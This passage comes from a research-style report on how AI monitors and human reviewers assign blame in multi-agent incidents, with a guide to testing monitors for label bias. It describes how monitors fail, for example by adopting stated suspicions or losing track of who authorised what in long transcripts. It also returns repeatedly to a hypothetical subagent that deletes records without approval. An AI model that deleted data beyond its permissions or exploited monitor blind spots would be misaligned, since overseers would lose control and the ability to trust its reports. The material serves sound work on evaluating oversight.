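| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

"Right" here means that at least one agent had suspected the true step. (The changes were calculated before rounding.)

Once the clause was gone, the free text almost never gave the answer away for the GPT-4.1 Mini agents. It sometimes did for the Claude agents, and leaving out those episodes reduced the gain from 26.7 points to 20.1. The auditor still did worse without the clause than it had with the raw documents, so the stated suspicion explains much of the damage but not all of it.

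### When is a suspicion worth passing on?

Deleting the clause helps when the agents are wrong and hurts when they are right. The net effect therefore depends on how often they are wrong:

Net change = P(wrong) × change when wrong + P(right) × change when right

For the GPT-4.1 Mini chains this gives 0.595 × 41.2 − 0.405 × 14.7, a gain of about 18.5 points. The Claude agents were wrong in only 27.2% of the corresponding episodes, so the gain is 0.272 × 26.7 − 0.728 × 9.0, or about 0.7 points. With these figures, deleting the clause produces a net gain when the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time for GPT-4.1 Mini and 25% for Claude. The Claude agents were only slightly above that threshold.

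Arslan also reports that overall accuracy for the GPT-4.1 Mini chains rose from 26.0% to 35.5% when the clause was deleted. Combining the two groups in the table gives about 31% before and 49% after, so the overall figures must include other episodes, which the paper does not identify. Those episodes would have to make up at least 28% of the total to lower 49% to 35.5%. The overall rise of 9.5 points therefore cannot be used to check the 18.5 calculated above.

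Arslan also found harm from wrong suspicions both with stronger auditors and in a second setting, a software delivery chain with six vendors. The table covers only episodes in which the agents' suspicions were wrong.

| Replication | Model playing the agents | Correct with the clause | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
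| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |
| Software delivery | GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.8% | 54.5% |
| Software delivery | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% |

More capable auditors were not reliably more independent. Without the clause, GPT-5 recovered the true origin 28.1% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen model had recovered it 45.2% of the time on the GPT-4.1 Mini chains.

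The loss from deleting a correct suspicion varied much more. For the two stronger auditors, it was 30.0 and 17.5 points on the GPT-4.1 Mini chains but indistinguishable from zero on the Claude chains. The software setting showed no detectable loss, probably because the rest of the record was enough to locate the defect. So the break-even point of about a quarter applies to one auditor in one setting, and a company would have to measure its own.

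None of this depended on the kind of role label discussed earlier. Every party was an AI agent, and nothing suggests that the auditor favoured one kind of agent over another. This also differs from the narrator effect, because the agents whose suspicions misled the auditor were not the ones asking it for a verdict.

A monitor could therefore treat "operator" and "subagent" identically and still adopt whichever conclusion is already on file. If the operator opens the incident by writing that the subagent deleted her records without permission, hers may be the only conclusion the monitor has when it starts. If the subagent's status report arrives first, the subagent could have the advantage. This seems likely, but it is an inference, because Arslan did not vary the order in which the parties filed. The experiment suggests that when both parties have filed and both are wrong, the monitor will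 usually pick one of their accounts and overlook the first agent.

### Accusations when nothing went wrong

Arslan also gave the auditor episodes with no defect and told it that there might or might not be one. In the 7,996 of these episodes where no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor accused nobody. This is evidence that the auditor does not invent accusations, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement, because an auditor that only repeated other parties' suspicions would also have accused nobody.

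When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude agents. When there was a real defect, it named someone in about 40% of episodes with either type of agent. Claude agents rarely raised false alarms, but when they did, the auditor named someone more often than it did for real defects.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. An earlier version stated that someone had introduced a defect, and the auditor accepted this false premise in 62.3% of the silent, defect-free episodes from GPT-4.1 Mini chains and 83.3% of those from Claude chains. A monitor asked who wrongly deleted the records may therefore name a culprit even if the operator approved the deletion and forgot.

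### Position can look like favouritism

One of Arslan's results initially looked like agents protecting their employers. When each step belonged to a different company, GPT-4.1 Mini agents located 37.2% of the defects that arose at other companies but only 6.1% of those at their own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

But with six companies, a defect at an agent's own company is a defect at its own step. The agent finds the problem in the material in front of it and attributes it to an earlier step. Arslan compared this with chains in which a single company owned every step, so there was no other company to blame. The agent immediately after the defect located it between 5.4% and 97.7% of the time, depending only on where in the chain the defect was. Dividing the same chain among three companies barely changed these figures, so ownership explained essentially nothing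 once position was held fixed.

GPT-4.1 Mini also tended to blame the first step. When a document was missing, it named that step in 95% of episodes, almost regardless of which document it was. The first step was always the certification of raw materials, so counting blame by role would show what looks like a strong bias against certifiers. But the agents may only have been naming whoever came first. Separating the two explanations would require moving the certifier elsewhere in the chain.

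Agent transcripts have the same problem, because the operator usually speaks first, the subagents act later, and the tool's output tends to come near the end. A monitor will appear biased against operators if it tends to blame early steps, or against subagents and tools if it tends to blame the last visible action. Results from Chen and colleagues give some reason to expect the second tendency. In one system they studied, where a central agent directs a fixed team, models found the decisive step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of the run and 8% when it fell in the first third.

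### Losing track of who authorised what

To check an account against the record, the monitor must also keep track of who was allowed to do what, and long transcripts make this harder. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this with an agent that pays a user's debts by bank transfer. They padded the transcripts with irrelevant email and file searches, up to more than 50,000 tokens (very roughly 40,000 words). They also made pairs of transcripts that differed only in whether the agent had broken a rule.

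Two of their four kinds of violation resemble the dispute over the deleted records. In one, the user asks the agent to pay the "Logistics Lead", a file identifies that person as Jake, and the agent pays Olivia. In the other, the user permits payments for one purpose only and the agent pays for something else. The monitor rated how suspicious each transcript was from 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted the average rating for harmless transcripts from the average for those with a violation.

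For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gap fell to about zero in the longest transcripts, and it was small at every length for the two kinds of violation just described. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures largely to overload, and argue that a monitor that can't keep track of events becomes suspicious of everyone.

The monitor's prompt may also explain some of the result, because it included the words "actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious". A monitor that noticed Olivia was the wrong person might have given the payment a low score because it was following that instruction. This would not explain why the gap shrank with length on the other violations, but it does make the poor results on authorisation hard to interpret.

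The gap recovered to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation when one model first extracted the relevant facts and a second model judged only those facts. But the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, so the first model was told what to look for. A monitor investigating a real incident would not have that guidance. If it loses track of the operator's original message in a day's worth of logs, it may have to rely on what the parties later said about it.

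## Are human reviewers more even-handed?

A company that doubts its monitor's verdict can ask a person to review the case. But people also treat humans and machines differently, and in most of the experiments below they blamed humans more than AI systems in the same position. Nearly all the participants were members of the public judging short invented stories, so a trained investigator with full logs might do better.

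### The same act by a person and by a machine

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies of a scenario in which one party gives an instruction, another hacks bank accounts, and people lose money. Participants from the UK and US rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. When a user told an AI system simply to make money and the system chose on its own to hack, 50 participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45.

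A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. The AI received 47 points of blame when the user had ordered the hacking outright and 74 when it had picked the method. Letting it pick the goal as well made no difference (73).

In the third study, another 160 people read versions with the human and AI labels swapped, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The table compares their blame ratings with those from the second study.

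| The instruction | Party judged | Blame if human | Blame if AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hack bank accounts" | Instructor | 86.8 | 57.3 | 29.5 |
| | Hacker | 87.1 | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| "Make money" | Instructor | 49.7 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| | Hacker | 93.9 | 73.8 | 20.2 |

Participants blamed the human more in every row, and also rated the human 13 to 26 points higher on causation. When the instructor had asked only for money, they still put most of the blame on the hacker, whether human or AI. When the instructor had ordered the hacking, so that both parties had done something plainly wrong, they put most of the blame on the human, whichever role the human had played. Language models showed a similar pattern, with labels mattering most where the evidence left room for judgement.

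Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the groups' average ages differed by seven years, so some of the gap may come from differences between the samples. The rest isn't necessarily all bias, because participants may have assumed that a person can refuse a criminal order more easily than an AI system can, and treated the label as evidence of how free each party was.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 participants. The studies described a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating between loan applicants, without indicating which member was at fault. Participants were randomly assigned to a version in which one human member worked with either a human colleague or an AI system. They then divided responsibility between the two on a scale where 100 meant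 that it lay entirely with that first human member.

Replacing the colleague with an AI system raised the human's share by 7 to 14 points. Participants gave an employee, Jo, 64 points when Jo worked with an AI and 55 when Jo worked with a colleague. Those who imagined being on the team themselves took 56 points when working with an AI and 45 with a colleague. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a colleague, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. A lack of autonomy may be a fair reason to hold the AI less responsible, but it isn't evidence that Jo made the mistake.

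### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in her account the operator's taking the blame protects the system.

One of Avery's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. A faulty device caused the autopilot to disconnect, and the pilots then made a series of fatal errors. According to Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, both the public and the official report concentrated on the pilots and treated the faulty device as an afterthought. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot and who is blamed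 for missing its mistake. One explanation, from *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), is that the nearest person's failure to step in is often the most visible part of the accident.

In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, observers held people more responsible when an AI system had a manual mode, even if they had no time or ability to use it. Avery asked 30 people about 16 accidents in which a self-driving car had told its driver to take over. They rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver's) to 100 (definitely the AI's), and the average rating was 12.5. No accident averaged above 28, although the driver had only moments to react in some of them.

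Those drivers were the last to act, which might explain the result whether or not a machine was involved. Avery therefore asked 130 people about a judge who had followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, which auditors later thought might reflect racial bias. A score of 50 meant that the judge and the adviser were equally at fault, and lower scores put more of the blame on the judge. The average was 46.8 when the adviser was a human expert and 37.6 when it was an AI.

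In a follow-up with about 40 people per group, Avery told some participants about research on how badly people perform when they take over from machines. Those participants averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. That is encouraging, but they had read an outright statement that such handovers set the human up for failure, which comes close to giving them the answer.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) shows a limit to the effect. In its first experiment, 260 people read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. A nurse either had to approve each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants blamed the nurse about equally in the first two situations and far less in the third. They blamed the AI the same amount in all three, so the blame did not shift from the nurse to the AI.

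The evidence is weaker for Elish's claim that blaming the operator protects the system. In a second experiment with 520 people, design failures raised the blame on the hospital's IT staff and board without lowering the nurse's. Carro and Lagnado found that adding a negligent developer to the story lowered ratings of the user and barely affected those of the AI. People seem willing to blame more distant humans when they are told what those humans did wrong. A reviewer who sees only the operator's messages and the agents' logs may never consider these more distant people.

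The number of machines described also affects how people assign blame. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this split reduced the user's blame from 50 points to 28, although the user had done nothing different. A reviewer in the deleted-records case might blame the operator less if the report lists the first agent, the subagent and the database tool separately than if it calls them all "the AI".

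Overseers may be more sensitive to a lack of control than the people who judge them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone while an AI system limited their choice of actions. After a crash that no action could have prevented, participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. Observers in the manual-mode experiments, however, blamed people for options they could not use. An operator and her reviewer could therefore honestly disagree about how much control she had.

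### Why do the studies disagree?

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. In three studies, 628 participants judged cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each contributed to some harm. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human.

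The human and the machine in these cases acted independently, with neither supervising the other, so participants had no reason to ask whether the human should have stopped the machine. This probably explains most of the conflict with the crumple-zone experiments. It does not fully explain Carro and Lagnado's results, where a human who freely chose to hack received 20 points more blame than an AI that did the same.

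The operator in the deleted-records case could fit either pattern. If she asked for an archive and the subagent deleted the records on its own initiative, she resembles the user who only asked for money, and people would mostly blame the subagent. If she clicked a confirmation box without reading it, she resembles the nurse who had to approve each decision.

Some of the disagreement comes from the question asked. An AI that hacked under orders scored 62 for causing the losses but 47 for blame. But Avery found that 35 people gave nearly the same answers about a driver whether they were asked about cause, fault, blame or legal liability. Answers can also differ when the question is who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected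 developers to pay more.

People also have trouble choosing between two machines. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Players saw their final score only after a series of decisions. After bad games they often postponed their attacks, although the timing of their defence mattered more to the score. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players tended to blame one of the AI agents, often the wrong one. They inferred this from the players' moves, however, and players may instead have kept aircraft in reserve because they felt exposed.

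### What happens to blame that an AI cannot bear?

Under American law, an AI system cannot be at fault because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors reassign the AI's share of fault. They asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among the AI, its user, the company that deployed it and the victim, then told them that the AI could bear no fault and had them divide the total again among the other three. Each juror judged two of four cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted business data.

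Of the 190 jurors who passed the checks on both cases, 36% had initially assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault in the data case because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". But three-quarters of all the answers assigned the AI zero fault, far less than the 74 points it received from Carro and Lagnado's participants. The jurors had learned a legal definition of fault and had to divide a fixed total, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately.

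Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript began with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then redistributed the AI's share differently.

| Juror | Victim | Company | User | What happened to the AI's 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | The company took all of it |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Everyone's share grew in proportion |
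| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and user took more than all of it |

If the company ought to answer for its AI as it would for an employee, both P099 and P033 shifted blame to other people. By that standard, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) did this. If scaling up the other shares is acceptable, only P033's answer counts as shifting blame, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). No group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

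Company incident forms could have the same effect. If a form has a field for the responsible employee or department but none for the subagent, a reviewer who blames the subagent must still name an employee or department, and the operator is probably the most obvious choice.

In the last part of the experiment, jurors saw how the percentages of fault they had assigned would translate into money. Some saw rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies victims any compensation if they are at least half at fault. Jurors rarely changed their percentages enough to move a party across a threshold. Those who did cited a new argument or a new assumption about the facts, and did not mention the rule or the money. Language models that judged labelled stories gave similarly uninformative reasons, so a human reviewer's written explanation may not reveal a bias either.

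### People and models on the same task

Few studies have tested people and models on the same task. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared 764 people with 800 Llama 3.3 70B agents in a game about foraging near a predator. In each pair, each player chose how much risk to take for a larger reward, and the pair faced the midpoint of the two choices. After each round, both players divided the credit for a success or the blame for a capture.

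People claimed 8.1 percentage points more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. The same self-serving bias was only 3.1 points in the agents. However, the agents' division of blame depended less on conduct. After a capture, the difference in risk between the two players affected people's answers nearly twice as strongly as the agents'. The comparison covers only one fairly old model, to which the researchers had assigned attitudes to risk. It also paired people only with people and agents only with agents.

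*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares people with 19 model configurations on medical cases. Asked whether patients were responsible for their own harmful behaviour, people averaged 4.42 out of 5 and the models 4.43. When asked about responsibility for the disease, models without extended reasoning were notably more lenient than people, while reasoning models were close to people. A monitor and a human reviewer could therefore agree about what the operator did but disagree about how responsible she is for the result.

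Human review seems more likely to replace a monitor's role bias with a different one than to remove it. People tend to judge a human harshly if that person was supposed to be supervising. The models in the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark mostly blamed the agent when a human had given it the task, though the incidents may account for that. If both tendencies are real, a human reviewer would sometimes correct a monitor that favours the operator, and sometimes overcorrect it. Nobody has given the same incidents to both human reviewers and AI monitors, so the size of either bias is unknown.

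These experiments also didn't test the hardest part of the dispute over the deleted records, which is deciding whom to believe when an operator and a subagent contradict each other. Participants were told or saw what each party had done, and were then asked who was responsible. When the accounts conflict, people may err in the machine's favour, as the courts did when they accepted Horizon's figures over the word of the subpostmasters.

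## How can a monitor's impartiality be tested?

A company can test its own monitor by showing it the same incidents twice, with only the human and AI agent labels exchanged. An impartial monitor would reach the same verdict both times.

The idea comes from research on hiring. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Because the assignment was random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

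A monitor is easier to audit than an employer. The economists had to compare averages across many applications because an employer who received one résumé under two names would notice. If a model keeps no memory between conversations, a tester can show it each version of an incident separately and compare the verdicts directly. But as in résumé audits, the label can signal more than the trait being tested. A name may suggest an applicant's social class as well as race, and the word "operator" suggests authority and knowledge of the business as well as a human being.

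### Existing tests that swap labels

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) applied the résumé method to current models. Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. He had written the documents without AI help, and he changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Claude". He registered his hypotheses in advance, ran a pilot to work out how many ratings he needed, and collected 10,944 ratings for about $36. Changing the filename typically moved a model's average rating by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

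Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields such as lending and hiring, and gave samples of them to 11 models. Changing a person's or source's credentials changed 5.8% of decisions on average, and changing names or other demographic details changed 2.2%. To measure noise, they used 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and estimated that about 5% of decisions flip by chance. The average effect of credentials is therefore barely above noise and the effect of names is below it, though in finance credentials changed 22.6% of decisions. Three of the models changed fewer than 1.5% of their decisions in the whole experiment, so a single noise figure doesn't suit every model, and a tester needs to measure the noise rate of the particular monitor on the particular set of incidents being used.

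A test called TrustSwap covers disputes over evidence. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, gave models factual claims to check, with evidence from sources that carried labels such as "high" or "low" trust. They then swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence. The models' confidence moved in the appropriate direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, and so did their requests for more evidence. But when a model was confident before or after the swap, its verdict also changed in 4 to 23% of cases for the Qwen3 models and in up to half for another model.

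Su and colleagues hold that a trust label should never change a verdict. This is stricter than the earlier definition of impartiality, which lets a label count when the evidence is incomplete. Most of the verdict changes were to or from "not enough information", which the looser definition might allow. Others fail both standards. When one of their models switched between "supported" and "refuted", the label swap had usually lowered the ratings of all the high-trust sources at once, which could justify doubt but not the opposite verdict.

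Other tests cover parts of the problem. *JudgeBiasBench*, from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), measures 12 biases in judges, including authority, gender, race and position bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes 50 pairs of answers by Gemini Pro and Claude that an unbiased judge should call a tie. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave people and AI models literary passages with no label, a true label or a false one, and found that AI judges favoured the "human" label by 25.8 percentage points. The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark of Li and colleagues changes the judge's own role but not the labels on the other parties. None of these tests swaps "operator" and "subagent" in the record of an incident, so a company would have to write its own test.

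### Writing incidents with a known culprit

Each incident needs one right answer, which is hard to arrange. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that failures in multi-agent systems often have more than one plausible cause, and that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at finding the cause than they are by accepting only one. A tester can reduce this problem by writing the company's rules into the incident, so that the record shows who did what and the rules show who should have acted differently. Two people should then judge each incident without seeing the labels, and the tester should drop any incident they disagree on.

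Real incidents are more lifelike test cases, and software can sometimes establish what caused them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly re-runs an agent's work from a chosen step and measures how much the outcome changes. If the records usually survive when the first agent writes its handover message afresh, the original message probably caused the deletion. A person still has to decide whether whoever caused the deletion had broken a duty.

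The deleted-records story needs some rewriting before anyone can swap the labels. In the original, only the operator may approve a deletion, so exchanging "operator" and "subagent" would change who had the authority as well as who was human. The solution is to attach rights and duties to two jobs, requester and executor. Every version includes the same page of company rules. Under these rules, the requester must check a list of protected records before approving a deletion, and the executor must have written approval before deleting anything, but may rely on an approval passed on by a go-between. In one version, the requester is a human employee and the executor is an AI agent. The other version swaps the human and the AI and changes nothing else.

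The tester can then give the story four endings:

| What the record shows | Party at fault |
|---|---|
| The requester wrote "archive", and the executor deleted the records without asking | Executor |
| The requester approved deletion in writing without checking the list, and the records were on it | Requester |
| The requester wrote "archive", and the go-between passed this on as "delete, approved" | Go-between |
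| The requester checked the list, properly approved deletion, and later forgot | Nobody |

The go-between is an AI agent in every version. The test includes an ending in which the go-between is at fault because a monitor that can choose only between two parties will seem to accuse one whenever it hesitates to accuse the other.

Each ending should be tested with three levels of evidence. The strongest includes the full chat, the command log and the rules. The next has a gap in the chat during the hour before the deletion, so the monitor has to reason from a ticket that mentions archiving. The weakest includes only the two parties' accounts, so the right answer is usually "cannot tell", even though the tester knows what happened.

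If a monitor's verdict changes with the labels that identify the human and the agent, that is clearly an error only when the record establishes what happened. Versions of the incident with the weakest evidence are still worth including because they show how the monitor will behave in cases that nobody can check afterwards.

A last set of versions labels the parties "Party A" and "Party B". If the monitor treats humans and AI agents differently, these versions show whether it is lenient to one or harsh to the other. Chae and colleagues used unlabelled ratings in the same way, and found that judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's.

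### Running the test

Models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four AI judges compare pairs of answers ten times on a Google cloud platform. On one set of questions, the share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from 0.13% for one judge to as much as about 10% for another. The changes were concentrated in close calls. Among comparisons where the main judge changed its verdict at least once, the rate of change between runs was around 40%. Ayyagari recommends running every item at least five times.

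The order of the accounts may sway a monitor's verdict even if repeating the prompt doesn't change it. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small models judged 100 pairs of answers. None changed a verdict when given the same prompt again, but each changed between 19 and 47 verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. A tester who always placed the human's account first might therefore mistake a tendency to favor the first account for a bias toward humans, and repeating the prompt might not reveal the mistake. In a pilot by Ayyagari, reversing the order made no measurable difference, but one of the two models that wrote the answers was stronger than the other, so many of the comparisons may have been easy.

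A sensible plan is to run each version five times, choosing the order of the accounts at random for each run and using the same five orders for both versions. The most common verdict counts as that version's result, and a tie counts as "cannot tell". The tester also runs the original version five more times. Any difference between its two batches of five is noise, because the incident is the same in both.

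The monitor should answer three questions about each incident: whether anything went wrong, who carried out the act that caused it, and who was at fault. Testers should score the answers separately, since Farzi and colleagues found that the label "Me" hardly affected the first answer but reduced blame in the third. Asking each question in a new conversation is safer, because a monitor that has just said that the executor typed the command may then blame the executor to be consistent. Chen and colleagues likewise score the responsible agent and the decisive step separately in TraceElephant, and average the results over three runs.

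The monitor should also be tested with its usual instructions, including any worked examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied how many of the example verdicts in a judge's prompt were acceptances. Examples that leaned towards acceptance raised the share of answers the judge accepted by 26.8 percentage points on one dataset and 15.6 on another, while examples that leaned equally far towards rejection had little effect. If a monitor's instructions include three sample incidents in which an AI agent is always at fault, the tester should try a balanced set before concluding that the model itself is biased.

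Someone should read a sample of the raw answers before calculating anything. The appendix to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT" and therefore counted every "INCORRECT" as correct. The researchers noticed because it reported no wrong answers from a very small model. A test of monitors could easily have the same problem, because a search for "agent" would also match "subagent".

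### From verdicts to numbers

Suppose a tester has 200 incidents, all with full records, in which either the requester or the executor is at fault. The monitor must name one of them. If blame follows conduct, the monitor names the same job in both versions, and so blames the human in one and the AI in the other. A flip means that it blamed the same *kind* of party both times. These results are invented:

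| Result over the two versions | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Right party blamed both times | 140 |
| Wrong party blamed both times | 16 |
| AI party blamed both times | 34 |
| Human blamed both times | 10 |

Four measures follow from this table.

- The *flip rate* is the share of incidents in which the verdict changes with the labels: (34 + 10) / 200, or 22%.
- The *directional bias* is the number of flips towards the AI party minus the number towards the human, as a share of all incidents: (34 − 10) / 200, or 12 percentage points.
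- *Accuracy by role* is how often the monitor blames a party of a given kind when that party is at fault. Each incident has an AI culprit in one version and a human culprit in the other. The monitor catches the AI culprit in 140 + 34 = 174 incidents (87%) and the human culprit in 140 + 10 = 150 (75%).
- The *false accusation rate by role* is how often the monitor blames a party of a given kind when that party is innocent. It is (16 + 34) / 200 = 25% for AI parties and (16 + 10) / 200 = 13% for humans.

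The difference between the roles is 12 points on both of the last two measures, the same as the directional bias. The figures must match when the monitor has to blame one of two parties, because failing to blame the guilty party always means accusing the innocent one. The measures can differ if the monitor can also answer "cannot tell" or blame the go-between. For example, it might excuse guilty humans by declaring their cases unresolved, without accusing any innocent agents.

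McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the labels made no difference, noise would still cause some flips, but a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. The test therefore ignores the 156 incidents in which the verdict held and compares the two kinds of flip:

(34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) = 576 / 44 ≈ 13.1

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 13.1 or more about three times in 10,000. The directional bias is almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 18 points.

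Some textbooks subtract one from the difference before squaring it, which here gives 12.0. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, this corrected version and the "exact conditional" version of the test both need considerably more data to find a real difference. The plain version above has the most power, and a variant called mid-p has almost as much.

The second batch of the original version helps to estimate how much of the flip rate is noise. If 6% of the verdicts differed between the two original batches, noise would account for only a small part of the 22%. If 20% differed, most of the flips would probably be noise, though the tilt towards blaming the AI party would still need an explanation.

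### How many incidents are enough?

A bias of 12 points is large. To find a smaller one, the tester needs more incidents, and the number depends on both the bias to be detected, d, and the flip rate, f:

n = (1.96 × √f + 0.842 × √(f − d²))² / d²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of finding the bias if it exists. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two screening tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi.

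| Bias to detect | Flip rate | Incidents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 22% | 118 |
| 5 points | 20% | 626 |
| 5 points | 10% | 312 |
| 2 points | 20% | about 3,900 |

To detect a bias of 5 points when 20% of verdicts flip, the tester needs (0.877 + 0.374)² / 0.0025, or about 626, incidents. With only 200, the tester would miss such a bias about two times in three. A small test that finds "no significant bias" is therefore weak evidence of impartiality, and the company should ask for the confidence interval. Repeated runs can reduce the number of incidents needed, as the third row shows. If taking the most common of five verdicts removes enough noise to halve the flip rate, the tester needs only half as many.

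Only independent incidents count in the formula. Twenty copies of the deleted-records story with different company names are closer to one incident than to twenty, and running the same incident again or presenting it at all three strengths of evidence doesn't add to the count. Popov had the same problem in a second study, where models wrote 90 texts from 30 short briefs, and he treated the texts as 30 observations.

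Writing 626 different incidents is probably the most expensive part. Running each one in three batches of five takes 9,390 calls per question, slightly fewer than the ratings Popov bought for $36. His texts were short and the models replied with a single number, so a monitor that reads long transcripts and writes out its reasons would cost much more.

### What does each measure miss?

A monitor that always blames whoever acted last would be useless, but it would do very well on most of these measures. In the deleted-records story, it would always blame the executor, human or AI. Its flip rate and directional bias would be zero, and its accuracy and false accusation rate would be the same for humans and AIs. If the executor were at fault in every incident, the monitor would also score 100% for accuracy, so the tester needs endings in which other parties are to blame.

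In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize two requirements for a judge. It should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the right answer unchanged (invariance) and change its verdict when an edit changes the right answer (sensitivity). They prove that a judge can score high on one and have any score on the other, and that a judge that always returns the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. They then tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Under settings that made them similarly steady, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the right answer.

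*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar weakness in an experiment with 493 pairs of responses written by a small model. In each pair, one response met a stated requirement and the other broke it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in 37.7% of pairs, stayed the same in 44%, and changed in the wrong direction in the rest. A tester can measure a monitor's sensitivity with the four endings by keeping the labels fixed and changing the record from one in which the executor acted without approval to one in which the requester approved carelessly. The monitor's blame should move from the executor to the requester.

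Directional bias has a different weakness as a measure, because opposite biases cancel out. Popov found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated documents labelled as Claude's an average of 0.10 points lower than the same documents under a rival's label, which looks like slight modesty. But the label lowered the rating by 0.56 points for a book chapter and 0.49 for an article about chess, and raised it by 0.75 for an answer to an economics exam question. A monitor might likewise favour humans in disputes over approvals and AI agents in disputes over technical faults, yet show almost no directional bias overall. A flip rate far above the noise rate, with flips in both directions, is a sign of this. The tester should then calculate the bias separately for each type of incident.

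Counting how often a monitor blames each kind of party in real cases does not show whether it is impartial, because the parties may not be at fault equally often. If subagents caused 70% of incidents and operators caused 30%, a perfect monitor would blame them in those proportions, and making it blame each equally often would require at least 20 wrong verdicts in every 100 incidents. The label swap avoids this problem because each incident appears once with a human culprit and once with an AI culprit, so humans and AIs are at fault equally often.

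False accusation rates from real cases are also an unreliable test of impartiality. If subagents are at fault more often than operators and the evidence is thin, a monitor that correctly takes this into account will accuse a larger share of innocent subagents than of innocent operators. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an accusation leads to, so it can't be settled with statistics.

### When uncertainty looks like bias

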